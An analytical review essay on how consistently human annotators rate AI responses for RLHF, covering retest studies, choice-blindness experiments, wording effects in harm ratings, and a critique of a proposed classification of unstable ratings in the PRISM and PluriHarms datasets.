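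Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things. That is possible, but the study can't show it because no annotator did the same task twice. Some of the mismatches may be ordinary inconsistency that a second round of scoring would also have produced. A five-point scale also forces ties, since an annotator who slightly prefers one of two good responses may give both a 4. Lichtenstein and Slovic could rule out random error because they had predicted which way the reversals would go, but Dsouza and Kovatchev had no such prediction.

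There was also little overlap between the pairs that annotators disagreed about in the two tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that the task matters more than the pair. But only two people rated each pair, and whether two people disagree is a poor measure of how difficult a pair is, so the overlap would be low even if some pairs were much harder than others.

The figures show that a ranking derived from an annotator's scores can differ from the one the annotator would give directly. How much of the difference comes from the format is unknown.

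### Answers built from a mix of reasons

Preferences can also vary when the task stays the same. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed an explanation for this variation in political opinions. They assume that most people hold reasons, which they call considerations, for favoring each side of most issues. A question brings some of these considerations to mind, depending partly on chance and partly on the wording, the preceding questions and recent events. The person bases an answer on an average of the considerations that came to mind.

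One of their examples is Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed at length. Sartori had many opinions about whether the government should guarantee people an income, but they conflicted, and he could not decide. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work.

An earlier survey suggests that many people are in this position. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) asked people what went through their minds as they considered three domestic policy issues. On a typical issue, about 40% gave reasons on both sides within a single interview, and about two-thirds did across two interviews a month apart. The method may have inflated these figures, because half of the sample had to say what each side of the issue brought to mind before answering. In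 that paper, Zaller and Feldman also leaned toward a different rule, in which one dominant consideration decides the answer rather than an average.

A small example shows how much variation this process can produce. A hypothetical annotator is judging an AI response that declines to take a side on abortion, and has ten considerations to draw on, six favorable and four unfavorable. Some concern the value of balance on a divisive subject, and others concern the frustration of getting no answer. Each time the annotator judges the response, three of the ten come to mind at random, and the annotator approves if at least two are favorable.

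Suppose an annotator has ten considerations about a response, six favorable and four unfavorable, and approves the response if at least two of three drawn at random are favorable. Of the 120 ways to draw three, 20 give three favorable considerations and 60 give exactly two, so the annotator approves 80 times in 120, or 67% of the time. The chance of giving the same verdict on two occasions is 0.67² + 0.33², or about 56%, even though the considerations never change and the annotator makes no mistakes.

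The variation is also large on a scale from 0 to 100. If a favorable consideration counts as 100 and an unfavorable one as 0, the average of three considerations is 100 about 17% of the time, 67 about 50%, 33 about 30% and 0 about 3%. Two scores from this annotator would differ by at least 33 points 63% of the time.

Stability depends on how lopsided the considerations are:

| Favorable and unfavorable considerations | Chance of approving | Chance that two verdicts match |
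|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 and 4 | 67% | 56% |
| 7 and 3 | 82% | 70% |
| 8 and 2 | 93% | 88% |
| 9 and 1 | 100% | 100% |

Annotators with seven considerations on one side and three on the other would therefore repeat their own verdict about 70% of the time, close to the 68% that either weak preferences or a mixture of firm and absent ones can produce. The rate also depends on how many considerations come to mind. With six favorable and four unfavorable, the chance of a match is 52% if the annotator thinks of only one and 61% if the annotator thinks of five. More thought makes the verdict steadier, which fits Jenke and King's finding that people reversed themselves more often when rushed.

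### How being torn differs from having no opinion

An annotator with five considerations on each side repeats a verdict half the time, as does someone with no opinion who tosses a coin, so a retest can't be used to distinguish them. But they should respond differently to a hint. If a mention of fairness in the task instructions ensures that one of the three considerations that come to mind is favorable, the torn annotator disapproves only when the other two are both unfavorable. Their chance of approving rises from 50% to 72%, while the coin-tosser's stays at 50%.

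Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment that shows such a shift. When interviewers asked Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States, 37% said yes. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favored, support for admitting communist reporters rose to 73%. The first question presumably made people think about treating both countries alike. Zaller and Feldman note that such effects occur among informed as well as uninformed people.

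The test is imperfect because people with no opinion can also respond to hints, as the guesses about the Monetary Control Act showed. Answers can therefore shift with the wording even when respondents had never thought about the subject before.

The model also predicts that answers become more stable if a question always brings the same considerations to mind. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) compared questions that mentioned reasons for each position with versions that left them out. Including the reasons changed the level of support on two of four issues, but there was only modest evidence that it made answers more stable. Zaller later acknowledged that a fuller version of the model overlooks some "harder-to-shape" attitudes.

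The difference between the two cases matters for training. Over many occasions, the annotator with six favorable considerations and four unfavorable ones would give the response an average score of 60, which reflects how that person weighs the issue. An annotator who tosses a coin would have an equally stable average, but it would reflect no view of the response. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. They worry that the same variation could come from someone with no preference, or from features that a model should not learn, such as wording and presentation order.

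### Harm ratings for two versions of a request

If wording affects which considerations come to mind, people may rate a rephrased request differently from the original. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PluriHarms, a public dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The annotators rated what users ask an AI rather than choosing between AI responses.

The researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same annotators had rated. This gave seven pairs of prompts and 673 observations, each consisting of one annotator's ratings of both prompts in a pair. A researcher judged three pairs to be equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in each of the other four. For the equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 observations (16.7%).

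| Pair judged equivalent | Observations | Average harm ratings | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about public information | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Questions about computer security | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Requests for dangerous technical instructions | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The pairs differ greatly, which the overall figure does not show. The researcher counted the two questions about public information as equivalent because neither was harmful, but they were not versions of the same question. Without that pair, the share of large differences is 42 out of 181, or 23%. The low rate for harmless questions is partly an effect of the scale, because few ratings can differ by 30 points when most are close to 0.

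The differences could come from annotators' inconsistency as well as from the wording. In the computer security pair, more than a fifth of annotators changed their rating by over 30 points, but the average rating moved by only 1.1 points. Increases and decreases nearly canceled out, as they would if annotators were inconsistent. The averages show no sign of a shared reaction to the wording, though some people may have found the first version more alarming and others the second. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often the same annotators change their rating of an identical prompt, but PluriHarms contains no identical repeats.

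The dangerous request provides better evidence of a wording effect, because random inconsistency would not lower the average for one version by 15 points. However, the annotators may have thought the two requests really differed, for example if one sounded more reckless. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that only one researcher judged which prompts were equivalent and that others could reasonably disagree.

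A follow-up survey asked 15 people to rate two pairs of reworded prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between versions, and the shift was statistically significant for one of the pairs. Yet only two participants (about 13%) changed any rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, since an average shift that large would normally require many more people to move that far. With so few participants and prompts, the survey adds little to the main analysis.

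### Annotators who missed a swapped response

If people construct preferences as they answer, they may not remember them well afterward. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method from psychology in which researchers secretly replace a person's choice and see whether the person notices. Psychologists call it choice blindness when the person doesn't notice.

Wu recruited 50 people online. For each of 20 prompts, participants read two AI responses and selected the one they thought was better. After half of these choices, a new page showed a single response, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of these pages, the response was the one they had rejected. Participants could not go back and compare the two.

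They detected the swap in 18 of 200 trials, or 9%. In the original experiment of this kind, which used photographs of faces, people detected 13% of swaps. In a later experiment that reversed people's answers to moral questions, they detected between 33% and 50% of the reversals. People may find it easier to recognize a moral position they already hold than a judgment they made seconds earlier about unfamiliar text, although the experiments differ in other ways.

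One participant saw two answers to a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the one about an association with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Wu sees the results as evidence that annotators construct their preferences. But the experiment measured whether people noticed a swap and said so. Participants never saw the two responses again and chose a second time, so we can't tell from the results how many would have chosen differently. Someone could firmly prefer the more accurate of two answers, forget its exact wording a moment later, and still pick it if they saw both again. Wu lists test-retest stability as a subject for future research.

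The participants' explanations suggest that many did remember something about their original choice. Wu used language models to compare each explanation with the two responses, then checked the results:

| What the explanation referred to | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The response the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |
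| The swap itself (detected) | 18 | 9.0% |

Only the 42 explanations that drew on the swapped response clearly show people defending a choice they had not made. In 69 other trials, participants justified their original choice while looking at a different response. They may have remembered their reasons and barely read the page. The 71 vague explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", are consistent with almost any interpretation.

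The detection rate may also understate how many people noticed the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the response was not the one they had chosen, so criticizing it did not count. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward, though the questionnaire may have prompted some of them to work it out. Some swaps may have been hard to spot because the selection rules allowed pairs of very similarly worded responses.

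Wu's margin of error puts the share of undetected swaps between 86% and 94%, assuming the 200 trials were independent. But all 18 detections came from 11 of the 50 participants, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

Stronger evidence that a swap can change preferences comes from research outside AI feedback. Wu cites one experiment in which swapping people's choices of faces affected their later choices, and another in which reversing their political answers shifted how they intended to vote. Nobody has yet shown this for ratings of AI responses.

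Wu also argues that annotators who don't object to a swap corrupt the training data, and separately tested how reward models respond to reversed labels. But in ordinary annotation, the system records the response the annotator selected and nobody swaps it afterward, so the 91% of swaps that went undetected is not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong.

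## Telling the kinds of unstable rating apart

An annotator who scores the same response 90 on one day and 50 on another may have no opinion of it, be torn about it, or have misread it once. The two scores alone don't show which. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the position paper that contains the "Hello" example, sorts ratings into four kinds and proposes checks for telling them apart.

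| Kind of rating | How it arises | What should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task demands it | Different ratings of an identical item at different times |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Different ratings of equivalent items in different words |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator is confused or inattentive, or reads the criterion differently | Illogical ratings, or groups that treat an item differently |
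| Genuine but uncrystallized preference | The annotator has a real view that is not yet settled | Moderate shifts on a contested subject |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend handling the kinds differently because they consider a non-attitude worthless as training data and a constructed preference weakly informative. Their examples of artifacts come from PRISM. In one, an AI was asked when the world would end and repeated the question word for word. An annotator scored this reply 1 once and 47 another time, and the researchers infer that the annotator didn't read it properly when giving it 47. Their only example of an uncrystallized preference is an annotator's scores of 63 and 85 for the AI's agreement with the statement about insurrection.

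### A model in which the preference may be missing

The formal version starts with what annotator a prefers on item x, written θ:

θₐ(x) ∈ {0, 1, ∅}

The values 0 and 1 stand for the two possible preferences in a comparison, and ∅ means the annotator has none. Researchers can't observe θ. They see only a response, rₐ(x, c), given under some condition c, which covers the timing, wording, order and instructions. If θ is ∅, the response is noise. If the annotator has a preference but the condition distorts it, the response partly reflects the condition. A single response looks the same in all these cases, so the researchers propose collecting at least two under different conditions. For any two conditions that ask the same thing, they expect

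P(rₐ(x, c₁) = rₐ(x, c₂) | θₐ(x) ≠ ∅) ≈ 1

In words, someone who has a preference will almost always give the same answer twice.

The model leaves no room for weak preferences. An annotator who chooses response A 75% of the time gives matching answers in only 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of repeats, which is closer to a coin-tosser's 50% than to the expected 100%. The model also does not separate constructed preferences, artifacts and uncrystallized preferences. The researchers say these differ in how the answers vary and are not separate values of θ.

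### Four measures of consistency

Temporal consistency is the share of repeated items that an annotator rates the same way both times. For n repeated items,

Tempₐ = (1/n) × Σ 1[rₐ(x, c₁) = rₐ(x, c₂)]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Framing consistency applies the same formula to framing pairs, and order consistency applies it to pairs of responses shown in opposite orders. Exact matches are too much to ask on a scale up to 100, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest counting two scores as a match if they differ by no more than a set tolerance, such as 15 points. They chose 15 because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in annotators' scores in the datasets they studied.

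Suppose an annotator rates five responses twice:

| Response | First score | Second score | Difference | Match within 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a greeting | 80 | 78 | 2 | Yes |
| Answer about a capital city | 95 | 90 | 5 | Yes |
| Pasta recipe | 70 | 52 | 18 | No |
| Advice on leaving a job | 60 | 72 | 12 | Yes |
| Neutral answer on abortion | 85 | 40 | 45 | No |

Three of the five match, so temporal consistency is 0.6. It would be 0.4 with a tolerance of 10 points and 0.8 with a tolerance of 20. The researchers allow a correlation between first and second scores as an alternative. That correlation is 0.23 here, but it would be 0.68 without the abortion item, because one large shift can dominate a correlation across so few items.

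The threshold for a low score on this measure also depends on how the annotator uses the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a value near 0.5, the rate for someone tossing a coin between two responses, indicates non-attitudes. But an annotator who picks scores at random from the whole 100-point scale would give two scores within 15 points of each other only about 28% of the time. One who picks at random between 70 and 100 would do so 75% of the time, and would look fairly consistent without distinguishing between responses at all.

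Cross-item consistency is meant to show whether an annotator takes a coherent position on several items that involve the same value, such as privacy. The researchers define it as the correlation between the annotator's ratings of different items in the set:

Crossₐ = Corr(rₐ(x), rₐ(x′))

This doesn't work for a single annotator if the correlation covers every ordered pair of different items, because it then always equals −1/(n − 1) for n items, unless all the scores are the same. With five items, it is −0.25 whether the annotator has firm principles or answers at random. A researcher could correlate scores on one item with scores on another across many annotators, but that would describe the group and not any one person.

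Ghafouri and colleagues link low temporal consistency to non-attitudes, low framing consistency to constructed preferences, and low order consistency to satisficing or to anchoring on whatever came first. These links are loose, because one kind of unstable rating can fail the check linked to another. The annotator in the earlier example with six favorable and four unfavorable considerations has a constructed preference, but would repeat a verdict on an identical response only 56% of the time and so fail the temporal check. Someone with no opinion who reacts to an alarming word would fail the framing check.

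### Coding the published cases

The researchers applied the classification to 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator's scores for identical responses differed by at least 15 points. All 44 had failed the temporal check, so under the link just described, they would all count as non-attitudes. The researchers instead read each case, coded it on five dimensions, and chose a label using the codes as a guide rather than a fixed rule.

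Content type has five options: generic, factual, subjective (a matter of taste or circumstance), value-laden, and task-based (a request for a product such as a story or code). Response quality can be clearly good, clearly bad, mixed, or dependent on who is judging. For the score pattern, the researchers treat scores of 20 or below and 80 or above as extreme and those in between as moderate. They separately note when both scores in a pair fall on the same side of 50. Evaluative complexity is whether judging the response calls for one criterion, several that agree, or several that conflict. Last, the coder decides whether it is implausible, moderately plausible, or plausible that anyone would hold a stable preference about this kind of content.

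The two best-known cases show how these judgments lead to a label. In one, an annotator scored the reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In the other, a user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model. The AI said it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character meant looking at their statements and actions over time. The same annotator scored this neutral answer 87 and 54. The published rules give these codes:

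| Dimension | Reply to "Hello" | Answer about a role model |
|---|---|---|
| Content type | Generic | Value-laden |
| Response quality | Clearly good | Depends on who is judging |
| Score pattern | Extreme to extreme | Extreme to moderate, same side of 50 |
| Evaluative complexity | One criterion | Several that conflict |
| Plausibility of a preference | Implausible | Plausible |
| Label | Non-attitude | Constructed preference |

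For the greeting, the researchers could find only one criterion, whether the reply was appropriate, and it plainly was. They could not think of a preference that would lead someone to score it higher or lower, so they concluded that the annotator had none. The answer about West could seem balanced or evasive, and they think the annotator noticed its balance on one occasion and its evasiveness on the other.

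### How much the labels depend on the coder

Both explanations are reasonable, but they depend little on the scores. One annotator scored a reply to a thank-you message 100 and 50, which Ghafouri and colleagues called a non-attitude. They called another pair of scores, also 100 and 50, a constructed preference in a case where the user asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings and the AI gave advice on writing a cookbook. The labels differ because the coder could think of reasons to like or dislike the cookbook advice but not the reply to the thank-you message.

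The label therefore depends partly on the content itself. The researchers report that content type strongly predicted the label and take this as evidence that the classification reflects a real distinction. But the coder had already recorded the content type and used the content to judge whether a preference was plausible, so a strong association was likely even if annotators changed their scores for the same reasons on every kind of content.

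The researchers also argue that no plausible preference could produce scores of 10, 50 and 100 for one greeting. A fixed preference could not, but it could not produce scores of 87 and 54 for the answer about West either. In that case, the researchers accept that the annotator may have switched between criteria. Someone rating a greeting could do the same, for instance by finding "How can I help you today?" friendly on one occasion and canned on another.

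The PRISM task may have encouraged such switches. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) explain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing the number, and had no guidelines on what makes a response good. An annotator could put a greeting at "Perfect" because nothing was wrong with it, or in the middle because there was nothing to admire. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores. Participants also scored up to four models' replies to their opening message together, so a greeting might have earned a lower score beside a warmer one. From the second message on, they scored two replies from the same model side by side. If some of the identical replies appeared together in this way, their different scores would not show a change over time. Neither paper reports whether this happened.

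The boundary between non-attitudes and artifacts is also unclear. The researchers inferred careless reading when an annotator gave a moderate score to the reply that only repeated the question, but they inferred a non-attitude when another annotator scored the same accurate answer about geocaching 89 one time and 15 another. Careless reading could explain the 15 just as well, since people have an obvious reason to prefer a factual answer that is accurate. The rules for artifacts mostly cover high scores given to bad responses, so a careless low score for a good response is likely to be classified as a non-attitude.

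In the uncrystallized case, Ghafouri and colleagues say that neither 63 nor 85 is extreme, but their own rule counts any score of 80 or more as extreme. By that rule, the case's scores follow the same pattern as those in the case about West. The content doesn't clearly separate the two cases either, because an AI that agrees with a political statement could seem honest or inappropriately partisan. A coder could reasonably label both cases as constructed preferences or both as uncrystallized.

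In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues treated a different pattern as a sign of non-attitudes, in which an annotator scores the less harmful of two prompts as more harmful. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a much more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that no coherent set of values could produce these scores, though they concede that confusion about the scale might. If the annotator had the scale backward, the intended scores would be 0 and 94, with the more graphic version rated more harmful. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators saw an example for each end of the scale, with a question about the weather in Seattle at 0. Every annotator also rated all 150 prompts, so researchers could check this annotator's other ratings for the same reversal.

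Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They call the classification interpretive, expect others to label borderline cases differently, and note that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores. They give no figure for how often independent coders would agree on the PRISM cases. They also point out that claiming some ratings are non-attitudes requires weaker assumptions than claiming that all ratings reflect preferences. This is a good reason to check whether ratings reflect preferences, but it doesn't help decide how to label a particular rating.

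### When annotators read the criterion differently

An annotator who reads a criterion in the same unintended way every time will pass every consistency check. Psychologists call the quality they want to measure a construct, and they use the term measurement non-invariance when one question measures different constructs in different people.

Suppose Ana, the annotator who always chooses the more informative response, and Ben, the one who always chooses the more comforting response, are asked which of two replies would be more helpful to a user who has just lost their job. Ana chooses an explanation of how to claim benefits, and Ben chooses an expression of sympathy. They may want different things from an AI. If so, separate reward models would serve them better than one. Or they may want the same thing, but Ben may take "helpful" to mean "kind". A researcher could ask each of them which response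 they would rather receive after losing a job. If both choose the explanation, they disagreed only about what "helpful" means.

Defining the term may not solve this, because a definition such as "assists the user" is itself open to interpretation, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. They suggest differential item functioning analysis, a statistical test that compares people from different groups who have similar overall scores on a set of items. If they still answer one item differently, that item may mean something different to each group. The analysis needs many people to rate the same items, as they did in PluriHarms. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so each response had far fewer raters.

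In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful. They treat disagreement between annotators as a sign of different perspectives on harm. The association fits that explanation, but it would also appear if people with more of this experience applied the word "harmful" to a wider range of things, such as content that is offensive but not dangerous.

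Ghafouri and colleagues classify non-invariance as a measurement artifact, although they say the resulting ratings reflect genuine preferences about a different construct. Their measurement artifact category therefore includes both Ben's steady choices and the careless 47 given to a repeated question, even though only the careless rating is likely to change in a retest.

### Inattention and better noise models

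A simpler explanation for many unstable ratings is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining annotators could tell clearly harmless prompts from clearly harmful ones. Yet one of those annotators scored two versions of the same dangerous technical request 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention should affect ratings of the clear prompts too, not just the reworded ones. They also cite the link between content type and label in PRISM, but this is weak evidence because the coder used content to choose the labels.

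The argument from PluriHarms is better, but people can pass an attention check and still lose focus later in a session of 150 prompts. Clear cases also need less attention, since anyone skimming a question about the weather will see that it's harmless. Lapses would not have to be very common to explain why ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. If each lapse affected one prompt independently and always caused a difference that large, annotators would have to misread about 9% of prompts (1 − 0.91² is about 0.17). Many lapses would cause smaller differences, so the true rate would have to be higher. Inattention could plausibly account for some of the differences, but probably not all, since Jenke and King found that even people who took their time reversed about 22% of their choices.

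Researchers can measure attention and stability separately. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, the annotators who repeated some of their judgments also saw pairs of identical responses, which tested their attention. An annotator who rates identical responses as different probably hasn't read them closely. Placing such pairs throughout a session would show whether people become less attentive around the time they give ratings they later change.

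Another objection is that a reward model already allows for noise and could model it in more detail. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this, but they argue that ordinary models treat errors as random and expect them to cancel out when developers combine many ratings, whereas some errors follow the wording or design of the task and do not cancel. Richer noise models could represent these patterns, and Ghafouri and colleagues think behavioral science can contribute by identifying which ones to include.

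One simple extension would add the share of annotators who have a preference, π, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = π / (1 + e^(b − a)) + (1 − π) / 2

The second term represents annotators who choose between the two responses at random. If 75% of annotators choose A, a π of 1 with a reward gap of 1.10 fits the data as well as a π of just over one half with a much larger gap. A single round of votes on one pair can't distinguish these possibilities. A second round may not either, because weak preferences can produce the same match rate as a mixture of firm preferences and no preference.

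## How often people repeat their rating of the same AI response

Few researchers have asked people to rate the same AI responses twice. In the most direct evidence, ten people judged 75 pairs of responses, judged them again three days later, and favored the same response 68% of the time. People who label other kinds of text, such as possibly offensive posts, repeat their labels at similar rates. The reanalysis of PRISM by Ghafouri and colleagues covers far more people and reports many conflicting scores, but its counts can't be used to calculate how often people repeat a rating.

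### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether people like it when an AI uses what it remembers about them. Participants supplied questions they had recently asked ChatGPT, and personal details and events from the past month. One of three leading models then answered each question twice, once with access to nine of these details and events and once without any. Participants compared the two answers on a five-option scale.

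Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same stored answers without seeing their earlier choices. The researchers counted a match whenever someone favored the same answer both times, even if the rating changed from "much better" to "slightly better".

| First judgment | Comparisons | Same answer favored again | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 34 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 17 | 58.6% |
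| All | 75 | 51 | 68.0% |

All 75 comparisons began with a preference for one answer, but participants could say "about the same" the second time, so some of the 24 mismatches may be ties rather than reversals. The tie option also lowers the agreement expected from guessing, because someone who chose among the five options at random would pick the original side only 40% of the time.

With only 75 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 78% even if the comparisons were independent. The true uncertainty is greater because the comparisons came from only ten people, and one unusually erratic person could shift the result. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in six if strength made no difference. The result for slight preferences alone is also compatible with random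 choice between the two answers, which would produce 17 or more matches out of 29 about 23% of the time.

Two features of the study could have made participants more consistent than ordinary annotators. They judged answers to their own questions, so they had more reason to care than a paid worker judging answers to a stranger's questions. An AI model had also screened 100 questions per participant and kept the 15 for which the memories changed the answer most, which removed many pairs of near-identical answers. But the same model wrote both answers in a pair, so often neither was clearly better.

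Because of the retest results, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 pairs in which participants had favored one answer. Even strong preferences did not recur in about a quarter of the repeats.

### Results that look like a retest

Repeat ratings stayed within one point in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, but the study had only eight annotators, who rated similarity rather than preference. Other studies report high reliability without asking anyone the same question twice.

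*LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about where to place advertising in AI responses. It repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. The split-half reliability was 0.975 when the advertising was labeled and 0.966 when it was not. This shows that the pooled result hardly depends on which half of the judgments it comes from, but it does not show that individuals are consistent. If 1,000 people each had a 60% chance of choosing response A, any random half would favor A by nearly the same margin, but each person would repeat their own choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

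Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, note that existing benchmarks contain no data on whether human judges agree with themselves. They measured the consistency of AI judges instead. Three models judged pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, by choosing one conversation or declaring a tie. Each model did this three times with identical instructions. Krippendorff's alpha across a model's three runs was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 for the three models.

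The most consistent of the three models gave the same verdict on all three runs in 61.3% of cases. When three verdicts are not unanimous, at most one of the three pairs matches, so two of its runs picked at random would match between 61% and 74% of the time. The ten people in the memory study repeated their choices at a rate within this range, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The models also had no memory of earlier runs, whereas a person might remember a choice made three days before.

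### Repeated labels on other kinds of text

Researchers have more often retested people who label text for other purposes. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of these were about machine translation. Most repeated items within the same session, and 15 gave too little information to determine the time between repeats.

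The time between two ratings matters because people may remember their first answer. Abercrombie and colleagues found two papers that tested its effect on consistency. Li and colleagues (2010, not the PluriHarms team) asked people to match words in a sentence with words in its translation. Self-agreement fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found that ratings became more inconsistent as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days. A retest within one session therefore tends to make annotators look more consistent than a retest a week later would.

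In their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues recruited American crowdworkers to label 50 items in each of four tasks and relabel them two weeks later. Of the 30 who began, 16 completed everything.

| Task | Options | One person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
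| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

People changed their own label 26% of the time and differed from someone else 33% of the time. If everyone had the same probability of giving each label to an item, and labels varied only by chance, the two rates would be equal. The gap of 7 to 8 percentage points suggests that people held different views or read the items differently, but much of the disagreement between two people could reflect the same inconsistency that leads one person to change a label.

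These rates probably understate how consistent people are on ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed on. They acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may also come from inattention.

The first two tasks in the table involve social judgments, and the other two concern grammar and meaning. Abercrombie and colleagues expected the social tasks to be more subjective, with people disagreeing with each other but staying consistent with themselves. The results did not show this. The only statistically significant difference in self-agreement was between the sentiment task and the task about what an expression refers to.

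Raw percentages also make tasks with two options look more consistent, because more answers match by chance. If annotators had used every option equally often, kappa would be about 0.49 for offensiveness, 0.54 for sentiment, 0.59 for whether one sentence follows from another and 0.61 for reference. Offensiveness would drop from second place to last. The order of the tasks depends on the measure, and 16 people are too few to establish which order is right.

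The researchers also hoped to use self-agreement to explain why people disagree. They proposed that an item is subjective if people disagree with each other but repeat their own labels, and ambiguous if people agree neither with each other nor with their own earlier labels. Two experts then read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications didn't predict either kind of agreement. The experts also often disagreed with each other, with agreement scores between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The classification of unstable PRISM ratings may be unreliable too, because it also relied on researchers' reading of the content.

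Scores on a long scale can change even more. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored the subjectivity of 250 texts. The correlation between first and second scores was 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other. In the second round, the two annotators' scores correlated at 0.68, so each agreed more with the other than with their own earlier scores.

This could mean that both annotators had changed how they used the scale, but the choice of texts could also explain it. The researchers compared texts whose first scores were less than 3 points apart, 24 to 26 points apart, and more than 50 points apart. Texts with very large disagreements are likely to include scores that were unusually high or low by chance. Most of those chance errors don't recur when people score the texts again, so agreement between annotators rises even if nobody has changed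 their standards. The same selection weakens the correlation between each person's first and second scores.

Familiarity with a task doesn't guarantee stable labels. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels, although the expert had invented the labels. Many of the changes were small. In two of the myths, the expert often used the same label but started it one step earlier or later. One expert's reading of myths is weak evidence about annotators in general, but it shows that a person can be more consistent about one part of a task than another.

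### How PRISM collected its scores

PRISM has scores from far more people than any of these retests, but Kirk and colleagues did not design it as a retest. They recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 to study how people from different backgrounds respond to AI on divisive subjects. Participants completed a survey and then held live conversations with AI models. The whole task took 70 minutes on average.

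The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Participants wrote all their own messages. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message, and the model the participant scored highest on the slider gave two answers to each later message.

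The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, 27,172 messages and 68,371 scored responses. The researchers never arranged for participants to see an earlier response again, so exact repeats occurred only when a model happened to produce the same words twice for the same person. Because this is more likely with short, formulaic replies, the repeats are not a representative sample of the dataset.

### From 136 conflicting scores to 44

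Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of similar prompts from the same participant. They used software to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical prompts. They report 683 pairs at a similarity threshold of 0.90. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 136 pairs (19.9%).

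The search required similar prompts but not similar responses. The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs in three steps:

| Requirement | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| Similar prompts, with scores at least 15 points apart | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical responses | 65 |
| Same model | 44 |

In 70 of the 135 pairs with identical prompts, the participant had scored two different responses. Someone who gives 80 to a good answer and 40 to a poor answer to the same question is not being inconsistent, so more than half of the 136 "inconsistencies" are not evidence that anyone changed their rating of the same response.

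The last step removed 21 pairs in which different models had produced the same text, leaving 44. Ghafouri and colleagues describe these 44 as the most conservative test. But participants have no obvious reason to score the same text differently when it comes from a different model, so a retest rate based on identical responses could reasonably include all 65 pairs.

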